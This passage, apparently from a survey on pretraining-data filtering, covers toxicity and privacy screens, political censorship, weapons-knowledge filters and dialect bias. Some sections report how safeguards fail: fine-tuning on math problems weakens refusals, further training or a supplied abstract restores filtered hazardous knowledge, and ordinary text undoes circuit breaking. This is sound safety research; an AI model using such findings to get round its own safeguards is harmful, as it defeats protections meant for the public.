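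Documents that differ only in style provide such a test. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Style or Content?* why ordinary test pages aren't enough. They trained classifiers to tell two English translations of the Bible apart. One classifier trained on different passages from each translation, so it could use a passage's subject as a clue. It was right 94.9% of the time on test data with the same clue, but only 55.3% of the time when the test used the same passages from both translations, where guessing would score about 50%. On this second test, a classifier trained on the same passages from both translations scored 86.7%, and one trained with 40% of its passages shared scored 75.5%.

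A student classifier for educational value could rely on style when it should use content. Even with a strong style bias, it could still get a high F1 on its validation pages, because they come from the same web as its training pages, where encyclopedic style and educational content often go together.

To adapt the method, a developer could write the same explanation in several styles, have people confirm that the versions teach equally well, and train the student to give them all the same score. The developer would keep some sets out of training and use them to count how often a change of style reverses the filter's decision. Bible translations cover a narrow range of styles, so the test documents should include forum posts, spoken explanations and practical guides, and could also include different dialects.

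## Screens for toxic, sexual and private material

A screen removes pages that a developer doesn't want in the corpus however well written they are, such as hate speech, pornography or a stranger's medical records. Developers can build one with the same four steps as a quality filter, but screening raises problems of its own. Harmful pages are rare, so even a screen with a low rate of false alarms can remove more good pages than harmful ones. Losing a good page does little damage to a corpus, but a leaked record can hurt the person it describes. Whether a page is harmful or private also often depends on context. A slur in a forum attack is abuse, but a court report may have to quote the same slur, and a senator's name isn't private in the way a patient's is.

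### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is harmful, and a screen catches 95% of the harmful ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. A million documents then divide like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen removes | 950 | 9,990 (wrongly removed) | 10,940 |
| Screen keeps | 50 (wrongly kept) | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

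Precision is 950 out of 10,940, or 9%, so more than nine in ten of the removed documents are harmless. Precision would still be 9% if recall rose to 99%, but it would rise to 49% if the screen flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents at the original recall. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the screen is right about 99.0% of documents and a screen that removed nothing would be right about 99.9%.

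A precision of 9% may still be acceptable. The screen removes 10 or 11 harmless documents for each harmful one, so it is worth using if keeping a harmful document does more damage than losing that many harmless ones. The total loss is only 1% of the corpus. However, false alarms tend to be concentrated in certain subjects, such as sexual health or news of violence, and some screens also flag harmless mentions of particular social groups. A developer can reduce the loss with a cascade, in which a better judge rereads only the 10,940 flagged documents.

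### What the rubrics count as harmful

For the Hindi corpus in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Qwen2.5-32B scored 320,000 documents for toxicity on five levels:

1. Neutral text, suitable for all audiences.
2. Mildly inappropriate language, slight rudeness or subtle negative sentiment.
3. Some insults or offensive language, but nothing highly aggressive.
4. Strong hate speech, explicit threats, severe insults or harmful stereotypes.
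5. Explicit calls for violence, severe discrimination or extremely offensive language.

The levels describe how offensive the language is and include no rule for quoted text, so a judge that followed the wording closely could give the court report a 4. The toxicity prompt also doesn't mention sexual content, but pages with such content get the lowest score under the project's educational prompt.

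*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader scale, from 0 (safe) to 5. The judge gives the highest score that applies to any part of the text, so one sentence can set the score of a long page. Mild swearing gets a 1, so the faucet post would get a 1 if it contained the word "damn". A brief, indirect mention of political or religious beliefs gets a 2. A brief mention of crime or self-harm gets a 3, so most crime reporting would score at least that high. Slurs and conspiracy theories get a 4. Hate speech, violent threats and publishing someone's personal details without consent get a 5.

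The propella-1 rubric, by Idahl and colleagues, takes more account of context. Its levels are "safe", "mild concerns", "not safe for work", "harmful" and "illegal", and the judge must distinguish discussing a harmful subject for educational purposes from promoting it. The court report would probably be rated "mild concerns". But the rubric uses one scale for all kinds of harm, and "not safe for work" covers explicit sex, graphic violence and graphic medical descriptions. A developer who used that label to remove pornography might also remove some accounts of surgery.

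The same rubric has a yes-or-no label for personal data. Names of private individuals count, as do personal email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses, identity numbers, and medical or financial details about identifiable people. The names of public figures, such as politicians, celebrities and chief executives, don't count. Statistics about groups don't count either, and the names and institutional addresses of academic authors typically don't.

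The examples of personal data range from leaked databases to personal blogs with full names. If the faucet post were signed, it would get the same label as a stolen customer list. The label covers the whole document without marking where the personal data is, so a developer can't use it to delete only the name. Idahl and colleagues warn that their safety and privacy labels don't replace dedicated moderation systems and that someone could misuse the labels to find harmful or private pages.

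### How often screens get it wrong

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) uses labels that distinguish discussing harm from promoting it. Each page is labeled safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm, and only toxic pages should be removed. Clinical guidelines on eating disorders are topical, while a page that promotes anorexia is toxic.

The team wrote a prompt for GPT-4o and tested it on 491 web pages that two experts had labeled. The experts agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77). The table shows how well GPT-4o identified toxic pages.

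| Harm | Toxic pages in the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Illegal activity | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Any of the five | up to 167 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The judge did best on sexual content, perhaps because the words alone are usually enough to identify it. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak results on hate and violence to pages that merely report a hateful statement or a violent incident, as the court report does. The figures for self-inflicted harm are rough because they come from only 12 toxic pages.

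The team had refined the prompt to improve its results on this test set, so these scores are probably too high. On a public set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI, precision was lower, at 0.72, but recall was higher, at 0.91. The prompt also works much less well with other judges, and its recall on the web pages fell to 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B.

The base rate matters here too, because up to a third of the test pages were toxic. Mendu and colleagues also ran the prompt on a million pages from each of three corpora:

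| Corpus | Toxic | Toxic sexual content | Topical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 10.6% |

These shares count every page the judge flagged, including false alarms. In the expert-labeled test, it wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the pages that weren't toxic. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower in C4, where it flagged only 2.1% of all pages, presumably because ordinary pages are easier to clear than the difficult ones in the test. But even a 1% rate would mean that nearly half of the flagged pages in C4 weren't toxic.

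FineWeb has much less toxic sexual content than raw Common Crawl but almost as much toxic text overall, partly because the judge flagged more pages about self-inflicted harm. Its share of topical pages, which discuss a sensitive subject without being toxic, is three times that of Common Crawl. A screen that removed every page on a sensitive subject would discard more than a tenth of FineWeb's pages in addition to the toxic ones.

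#### Errors in the students

To screen whole corpora, Mendu and colleagues trained HarmFormer, a student model with 149 million parameters that takes up to 1,024 tokens. Measured against the judge's labels, its precision was 0.88 and its recall 0.81. On hate and violence, the student flagged only 44% of the pages that the judge had labeled toxic, and the judge had flagged only 61% of the pages that the experts labeled toxic. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge and the student both flag only about 27% of the pages that the experts labeled toxic.

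The Hindi project's student classified documents as toxic or acceptable with 89.6% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.74. These figures imply an F1 of about 0.94 for acceptable documents but 0.54 for toxic ones. In the full corpus, the student scored 498,892 of 83.6 million documents 4 or 5. These make up 0.6% of the documents but 1.7% of the tokens, because they average about 3,100 tokens, nearly three times as many as the rest. The developers trained the student on at most 512 tokens per document, so it probably scored many of these long documents based on their openings.

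Maini and colleagues compared several screens against scores from GPT-4o-mini. They wanted to catch as much unsafe text as possible, so they combined two models and used the higher of the two scores.

| Screen | Share found of pages scoring 1 or more | Share found of pages scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3, a moderation model | 10% | 26% |
| Small embedding classifier | 77% | 68% |
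| Qwen 2.5 7B with the rubric | 89% | 52% |
| Higher score of the last two | 95% | 75% |

The first two screens look worse than they are because they weren't designed to flag passing mentions of politics. The combined screen's 95% recall matches that in the base-rate example, but it also raises many false alarms because a page fails if either model overrates its danger. The team reports that the combination often gave higher scores to pages that deserved a 0, and accepts this as a tradeoff for a strict screen.

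Some of the smaller judges the team tried made strange mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses for self-harm and radiation exposure, apparently because the article jokingly called the sun a glowing ball that sends out radiation. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for "illegal activity". The Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 where both human reviewers and GPT-4o-mini gave a 0.

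### When the judge refuses to label a page

Commercial judge models sometimes can't label pages that human annotators could label, even if they found them disturbing, because the models' providers use content filters. Idahl and colleagues encountered this problem while collecting labels for propella-1 and had to label a small set of problematic documents by hand.

A judge model refuses most often on the pages that a screen most needs to recognize, so losing those labels does more harm than losing the same number at random. Suppose a sample contains 100 harmful documents and the judge refuses to label the worst 40. If the developer drops those 40, the student model learns only from the milder 60. The test set will probably lack the worst pages too, so the student's measured recall won't show how well it detects them.

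Filling in a default score can be worse. Busa-Fekete and colleagues recorded a 0 when their judge gave no usable answer, and in their quality filter a 0 counted towards removal. On the scale from *Safety Pretraining*, a 0 means safe, so the same default would teach a student model to keep the worst pages. Treating every refused page as harmful would avoid this but would flag some harmless pages. In the DataMan project, for example, GPT-4 refused to discuss a harmless film synopsis.

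A developer can avoid a provider's filters by running an open model, as the Hindi project did with Qwen, although the model may still refuse. Developers can also add text that people have already identified as toxic. Maini and colleagues trained their embedding classifier on 30,000 FineWeb pages and 9,000 toxic texts from the forum 4chan and two research collections. The added texts also give the classifier enough examples of a rare class, but abusive forum posts may not teach it to recognize a harmful page written in a calm, professional tone.

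### What removing toxic text does to the model

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) provided early evidence that models pick up toxicity from their training text. It tested five language models, and all of them produced toxic text within 100 unprompted attempts. GPT-1, whose training text was especially toxic, did so in fewer attempts than the others. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison couldn't show what removing toxic text would do.

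In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) removed toxic sentences from the training text of small language models. These models train on about 100 million words in under 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 hours for the standard model BERT. Removing the sentences slightly harmed the models' language skills but reduced their bias, measured by how often they preferred a stereotypical sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype.

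The drop in bias could have been a side effect of the lost skills, because better models in this study were generally more biased. To check, the team removed the same number of non-toxic sentences from another copy of the corpus. Bias fell by less, so toxic text itself seems to contribute to bias. Rewriting the toxic sentences with a language model, instead of deleting them, reduced bias only a little.

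#### Why some exposure might help

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text also made models worse at recognizing it and lowered their scores on most kinds of question answering. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite this finding in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They suspected that a model trained on little toxic text would also be harder to correct afterward.

Their explanation starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal numbers. A model has more concepts than it has independent directions, so some directions must overlap. If *v* is a direction of length 1, the entanglement of concept *i* is its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

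entanglement of *i* = max |v_i · v_j|.

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If the closest other direction is 60 degrees away, the entanglement is 0.5, so pushing the model one unit away from "toxic" would also shift that other concept by half a unit. In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell sharply as more examples of it were added.

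The team then trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, up to 25% of the mix. Before steering, more 4chan text made the models more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to detect from their internal activations. The team used those activations to steer the models away from toxic output. With steering, output toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text grew, then rose at the highest shares. The team doesn't recommend using as much as 25%.

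This supports training on some toxic text only if the developer corrects the model afterwards. If a company publishes the model's weights, anyone can turn the steering off and get a more toxic model than C4 alone would have produced. The models trained on 4chan also had more training text in total, and more informal conversation. Training another set of models with the same amount of polite forum text instead of 4chan would show whether the toxicity itself helped.

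#### Rewriting instead of removing

Maini and colleagues report another result that seems to favor exposure. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures and then taught all of them to refuse harmful requests, after which the models refused nearly every one. They then trained the models on school math problems, which can weaken such refusals, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

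| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscreened | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Also rewritten versions of pages that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Also dialogues refusing requests based on pages that scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% | not reported |
| Also articles explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% | 42.9% |

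Screening alone made the model slightly less safe, and the team concludes that a model needs to see sensitive subjects in a responsible context. For example, one rewrite turns a web page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the crime to a child. The team also inserted a warning tag into unsafe pages during training and steered the model away from text likely to produce the tag. This lowered the success rate to 8.4%.

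The screen in the second row is extremely strict, because even a page that briefly mentions politics or religion scores at least 2 on the rubric. Maini and colleagues didn't test the screen most developers would consider first, which removes only pages that score 4 or 5. The rise of five percentage points is therefore weak evidence about ordinary toxicity screens. The refusal dialogues and moral lessons also resemble the behavior the final test rewards, so much of the later improvement may come from practice at refusing rather than learning about sensitive subjects.

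Rewriting helped much more here than in the BabyLM experiment, but the two studies measured different things. A model can be less willing to help with a crime and still prefer stereotypical sentences, so it makes sense to choose a screen by the harm it should reduce. The case for exposing models to private data is much weaker, since a model doesn't need to memorize real people's phone numbers to recognize a phone number.

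### Screening and political censorship

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the tools for making models safe are also tools for censorship, because a filter works equally well whatever its owner wants to remove. Keyword lists can remove a particular event or name, while model-based filters can remove something more abstract, such as a viewpoint. Better language models make this easier.

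Filtering the pretraining corpus requires far more money and access than changing a chatbot's instructions, but it can also keep the model from learning certain facts at all. The model then can't repeat those facts unless someone supplies them later. Ball and Hackemann note that some people see jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules, as insurance against censorship. But a jailbreak can't recover censored facts that the model never learned.

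Ball and Hackemann's main evidence on pretraining comes from China. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* article on how Chinese companies remove "problematic" information from training data and compile keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". The Communist Party's newspaper has also been building a "mainstream values corpus" for training. Censorship can spread to models whose developers didn't intend it. Some Western models withhold information when users write in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the government's influence on the public text available in that language.

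None of these examples involves a judge model scoring pages under a political rubric, so the argument about rubric filters is hypothetical. But a government could easily build such a filter by changing a few lines of the rubric and keeping the same judge, student and threshold. Existing safety rubrics already contain political judgments. The scoring prompt in *Safety Pretraining* includes a sample text that says people should overthrow the government because it is corrupt, which gets a 4 for extremist beliefs and illegal activity. Taken literally, the same reasoning would cover many historical calls for revolution, including those against dictatorships.

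Ball and Hackemann support continued work on safeguards. They cite suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots and the help that unprotected models could give to criminals and terrorists, and they expect the stakes to rise as AI systems act more independently. Maini and colleagues argue that it is very hard to make a model unlearn something, which is another reason to screen text before training. This reason is especially strong for private records, whose subjects never agreed to their use.

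Ball and Hackemann propose two tests to separate legitimate screening from misuse. Screening is misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. Removing stolen medical records passes both tests, but removing criticism of a head of state fails the first. Hate speech is harder to judge because democracies disagree about what counts as hate speech.

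The second test depends on what outsiders can see. Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their training data and methods, at least to independent auditors, and they want enough competing models that users can switch. They concede that disclosure rules won't help where the state is the censor, so they also call for tests that detect missing information without the developer's cooperation. For a screen, useful disclosure would include the rubric, the threshold and a sample of the removed pages. The Hindi project comes close to this, because it published its prompts and cutoff and kept the documents it screened out as a separate subset.

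## Screens for knowledge that could help build weapons

Some developers also screen training text for knowledge that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. They want to keep certain facts out of the model so that even a jailbreak can't extract them, whereas they use toxicity screens to change the language it produces.

### Harmless and harmful science share a vocabulary

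Toxic pages often contain words that help identify them, but a page that could help someone build a weapon may read just like one for medical students, because fighting a disease and spreading it require much of the same biological knowledge. The harm also depends on what the reader already knows and what other pages they can find, and a judge that scores one page at a time has no information about either.

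SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of whether chatbots refuse the right biology questions. Its 542 prompts fall into three tiers: a narrow group of highest-risk topics that SecureBio would restrict, riskier topics that should be open to verified researchers, and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. A company that runs a chatbot can check who is asking, but a training-data screen makes one decision about each page for all future users, so it has no good way to handle the middle tier.

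Labeled examples are scarce too. Few people are qualified to label such pages, and a public collection of hazardous text would be dangerous. Researchers therefore use substitutes, most commonly WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. If filtering lowers a model's WMDP score, researchers take this as a sign that filtering would also reduce more dangerous knowledge.

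### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. They tried five kinds of classifier:

1. **Fine-tuned model.** A small language model learned from documents labeled harmful or harmless.
2. **Prompted judge.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, flagged documents that violated a "constitution", a set of written rules about CBRN content that works like a rubric. The team tried two versions of it.
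3. **Loss comparison.** The team specialized a model in harmful text, either by training it on such text or by putting examples in its prompt. A document counted as harmful if this model predicted it much better than an ordinary model did.
4. **fastText.** This simple classifier looked at words and word pairs.
5. **List of names.** A program measured how densely a document mentioned names from a list of sensitive items.

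The team had no labeled documents for testing the classifiers, so it generated some. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. The harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the same model that had not been trained to refuse. The team left the list of names out of this test because it covers only some kinds of harm.

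The prompted judge did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model for the full scan. The team also tried adding the prompted judge as a second step after the small model, and separately tried using the list of names alongside the small model.

### When the best judge made the filter worse

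Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of training examples. They measured harmful knowledge with WMDP and useful abilities with tests of science, general knowledge, math, code and prose.

The small model worked best alone. Adding the list of names brought no consistent improvement. Adding the prompted judge made the filter useless, since the resulting models scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered text. The increase could be chance, but the filter should have clearly lowered the score.

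Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. Real documents differ from the synthetic ones, so a classifier that does well on one kind may do badly on the other. The definition of harm may also be too subtle for a simple prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labeled examples. The way the two steps were combined may also matter. If a document had to fail both steps to be removed, the judge could only return flagged documents to the corpus, and it may have returned the ones that mattered most.

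The synthetic test was probably too easy. Every document answered an exam question about either ordinary science or a weapons-related subject, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the subject. The test had no news reports or histories that discuss weapons without teaching anyone to make them, and no technical papers that teach something useful for making weapons without mentioning them. A web corpus contains both kinds, and a filter's success depends on classifying them correctly. Harmful pages are also rare on the web but were common in the test, so a high F1 on the test is weak evidence of high precision in practice.

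The team also read samples of the documents flagged as harmful and found that they matched the target. This helped check precision, but it couldn't reveal what the filter had missed. A better test set would contain real documents from the corpus, including some that the filter kept, all labeled by specialists. Even then, developers should train a model on the filtered text before trusting a ranking of classifiers, especially one based on a gap of 0.02.

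### What the headline figure means

At the threshold the team selected, filtering lowered accuracy on the harmful-knowledge test from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8 points, which gives a reduction of

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%.

Chen and colleagues report that filtering reduced harmful capability by a third, although accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Both figures are correct, because accuracy includes lucky guesses. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model knew 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one knew 7.7%, about a third fewer.

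Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the drop is about five times its own standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 44%. The useful abilities did not drop significantly at this threshold, though the math results were noisy. The unfiltered model had learned little of the material, so the experiment can't show how well the filter would work for a model that had learned most of it.

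### Deep Ignorance: keywords first, then a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar filter in much more detail. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted models that knew little of the biology covered by WMDP. The filter is a two-stage cascade.

The first stage checks each document against a list of about 6,000 terms. Llama 3.3 70B extracted candidate terms from 24,453 scientific papers that the WMDP developers had classed as relevant, and the team kept those much more typical of these papers than of general biology. A document with fewer than two of the terms stays in the corpus without further checks, as about 92% of web documents did.

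In the second stage, a classifier checks the rest. The team trained ModernBERT-Large, an encoder model, on 198,184 documents. About 37% were papers with expert labels, and another 32% were such papers rewritten in other formats by a language model. The team added the remaining 30%, web pages labeled by Llama, because the expert-labeled documents were nearly all scientific papers. The classifier reads long documents in pieces and flags the whole document if any piece has a probability of being harmful above 0.0105. This threshold is so low that the classifier removes even documents it scores as almost certainly harmless.

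#### Precision and recall

The published precision and recall cover only the keyword stage. On a test set that included web pages, its recall was 98% and its precision was 44%. Without the web pages, precision was 58%. Recall may be lower on the web as a whole, because the keywords came from the same collection of papers as many of the test documents.

Precision on the real corpus is probably much lower. The keyword stage flagged 8.4% of web documents, but when the team raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94%. If the classifier is right, only about one in nine documents flagged by the keywords is relevant.

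Even a keyword list with high recall misses many documents at this scale. The web corpus had about 410 million documents, so 0.94% is nearly 3.9 million. If these are 98% of the relevant documents, the list missed about 70,000 others, nearly three times the number of papers in the WMDP collection. This estimate is rough, and many of the missed documents may mention the subject only briefly.

Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. By the team's breakdown, about two thirds of this went to labeling and writing with Llama, and less than a third to running ModernBERT on the flagged documents. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, notes that the main filtering run needed no large language model.

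#### Results in trained models

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions. It tried different combinations of filters for these two phases.

Many WMDP questions can be answered correctly without the relevant knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, and three language models all got the same 405 questions right without being given the question text. The team removed those questions from its multiple-choice test. It also ran a second test that presented each answer separately and counted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests.

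| Filter on web text | Filter in final phase | Multiple choice | Answers judged separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Keywords only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

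With the filters in the third row, the margin over chance fell by half on the multiple-choice test and by 84% on the other. These reductions are larger than Anthropic's, but the models, questions and filters all differed, so comparing the reductions doesn't show which classifier is better.

Removing every document that the keyword list flagged lowered scores on the general tests by only half a point. EleutherAI concludes that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. That may be true for benchmark scores, but a doctor or biologist might notice the missing material long before it had much effect on these tests.

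### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing material by training them on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The models improved but still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training by disrupting a model's internal processing of harmful topics, failed much sooner. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo it, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

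The filter gave no such protection against information in the prompt. When the team supplied a paper's abstract with each question, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could get hazardous information in the same way, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that its user could also search without the model. Circuit breaking helped against information in the prompt, but none of the defenses worked against further training combined with an abstract in the prompt.

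Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier safeguards, but the computing for one such run costs only about $50, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the harder part, because creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000. But the WMDP papers came from a public medical database, so the main difficulty is knowing which ones to choose.

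Maiwald and colleagues, working with the AI Security Institute, also tested whether filtering lasts when the removed data is easy to find. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 in computing costs, even for the largest model. The team selected the proteins by biological classification and similarity, without a language-model judge, so the result doesn't measure how well rubric filters work. It does show that even thorough removal may not last if someone can easily collect the same data again.

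#### Why this differs from toxicity

The good results in *Deep Ignorance* seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, whose model became slightly less safe when they screened out sensitive text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the results differ because filtering affects knowledge and behavior differently. A specific technical fact appears in few documents, so removing those documents can prevent a model from learning it. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn such behavior from many kinds of text. This explanation fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it by screening the same corpus for both kinds of content.

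### Removing tokens instead of documents

Both of these filters remove whole documents, even if only a few sentences are harmful. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports that in 5,000 of the WMDP papers, only 40.5% of sentences scored above its cutoff for hazardous content. Removing those papers would discard the other 59.5% too. A document filter can also miss a harmful passage in a long document that is otherwise harmless.

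Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to learn much about weapons, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They filtered the text in three steps:

1. They labeled tokens in a sample of documents with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognizable concepts. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. Neighboring tokens also counted if they activated one, so that the labels covered phrases as well as single words.
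2. They trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token, which it needs to tell a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer.
3. During training, they either hid the medical tokens from the model or let it read them without learning to predict them.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with removing whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less, and its advantage grew with model size. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. Trained with medical tokens hidden, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Their models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so they must have extended a trend line well beyond their data to get the 1/7,000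 figure. The exact number is uncertain, but the gap between the methods is large.

Token filtering also made it easier to teach the model when to refuse. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

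Here too, classifier scores were a poor predictor of which filter would work better. Token filtering worked better than document filtering, even though the token classifier had an F1 of 0.89 and the document classifier 0.94. The two scores measure different things, so comparing them directly means little. Rathi and Radford tested the token classifiers on real web pages like those they later filtered, and among these classifiers, higher F1 was associated with more effective filtering.

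#### How much noise it tolerates

Token filtering tolerates errors in the classifier's training labels better than errors in its final decisions. Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents, then gave every token the label of the text around it. Classifiers trained on these rough labels filtered only slightly worse. In another test, a strong token classifier trained on a weak one's labels became more accurate than the weak one, but a strong document classifier trained the same way ended up worse than the weak classifier that supplied its labels.

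Random errors in the final decisions did more harm. The best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Reversing a random tenth of its decisions would raise this to about 19%, since

0.89 × 0.1 + 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.188.

When error rates were low, even small increases in them made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold so that it flags more text. This hurts the model's other abilities, though large models can recover much of the loss from the remaining text.

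Documents that a filter misses may matter more as models improve, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from only a few of them. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that also trains a model against the unwanted subject, but this method relies on a classifier too, and any document the classifier misses stays in ordinary training. The project did not vary the classifier's quality, so it doesn't show how many misses the method can tolerate.

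Medicine is also easier to filter than weapons knowledge, because it is a large field with a recognizable vocabulary, while the dangerous parts of biology are small and mixed in with useful research. Rathi and Radford labeled their text with models far more capable than the ones they trained. A company building the most capable model available would have no better model to label its text.

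## Dialects and social groups that filters remove more often

A filter with a low error rate can still make many of its errors on the writing of particular groups. A rubric can cause this without naming any group, for example if it rewards clear writing and the model applying it treats a dialect's grammar as bad grammar. Few web pages identify their authors, so researchers have used school locations, "about" pages, dialect detectors and words for social groups to find out whose text the filters remove.

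### School newspapers and "about" pages

The earlier evidence concerns hand-written rules and reference-corpus classifiers, so it may not apply to rubric filters. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They compared the average scores (from 0 to 1) of 968 of the schools with local statistics.

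Schools scored higher if they were larger, or if their area was more urban, had more college graduates or had more expensive homes. Each effect was small. A doubling of home values, for example, raised the expected score by 0.01. But the effects add up. Compare a school in a fully urban county with one in a fully rural county, and suppose its area also has 40 percentage points more graduates and homes worth four times as much. The expected gap is

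0.069 + 0.4 × 0.059 + 2 × 0.010 = 0.11.

Even so, all the school and neighborhood features together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

An article's subject affected its score more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than pieces about food, while writing in the first or second person lowered a score by 0.05. The scores also had little relation to other measures of quality. News from unreliable outlets scored about as high as news from reliable ones. For essays from an English exam, the exam question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did.

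*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify the owners' occupations and locations, then tested ten filters on another page from each site. DeepMind's hand-written rules removed 42% of jewelry designers' pages but 16% of counselors'. A GPT-3-style classifier set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages removed a third of home inspectors' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five model-based quality filters.

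Location had the strongest effect on the filters that detect English. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because pages from Eastern Asia often mix English with another language. For the quality classifiers, topic usually had a stronger effect than location or whether a person or an organization ran the site.

### Sixteen filters and African American Language

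African American Language is a variety of English that many African Americans and some other people speak. It has its own grammatical rules, which let speakers leave out "is" ("he at home") or use "be" for regular actions ("he be driving"). In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested how 16 filters treat this variety compared with what they call White Mainstream English, the variety common in classrooms and news reports.

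They used a dialect detector to find web texts that were very likely in one variety or the other, and ran every filter on equal numbers of each. Thirteen of the 16 filters removed the African American texts more often.

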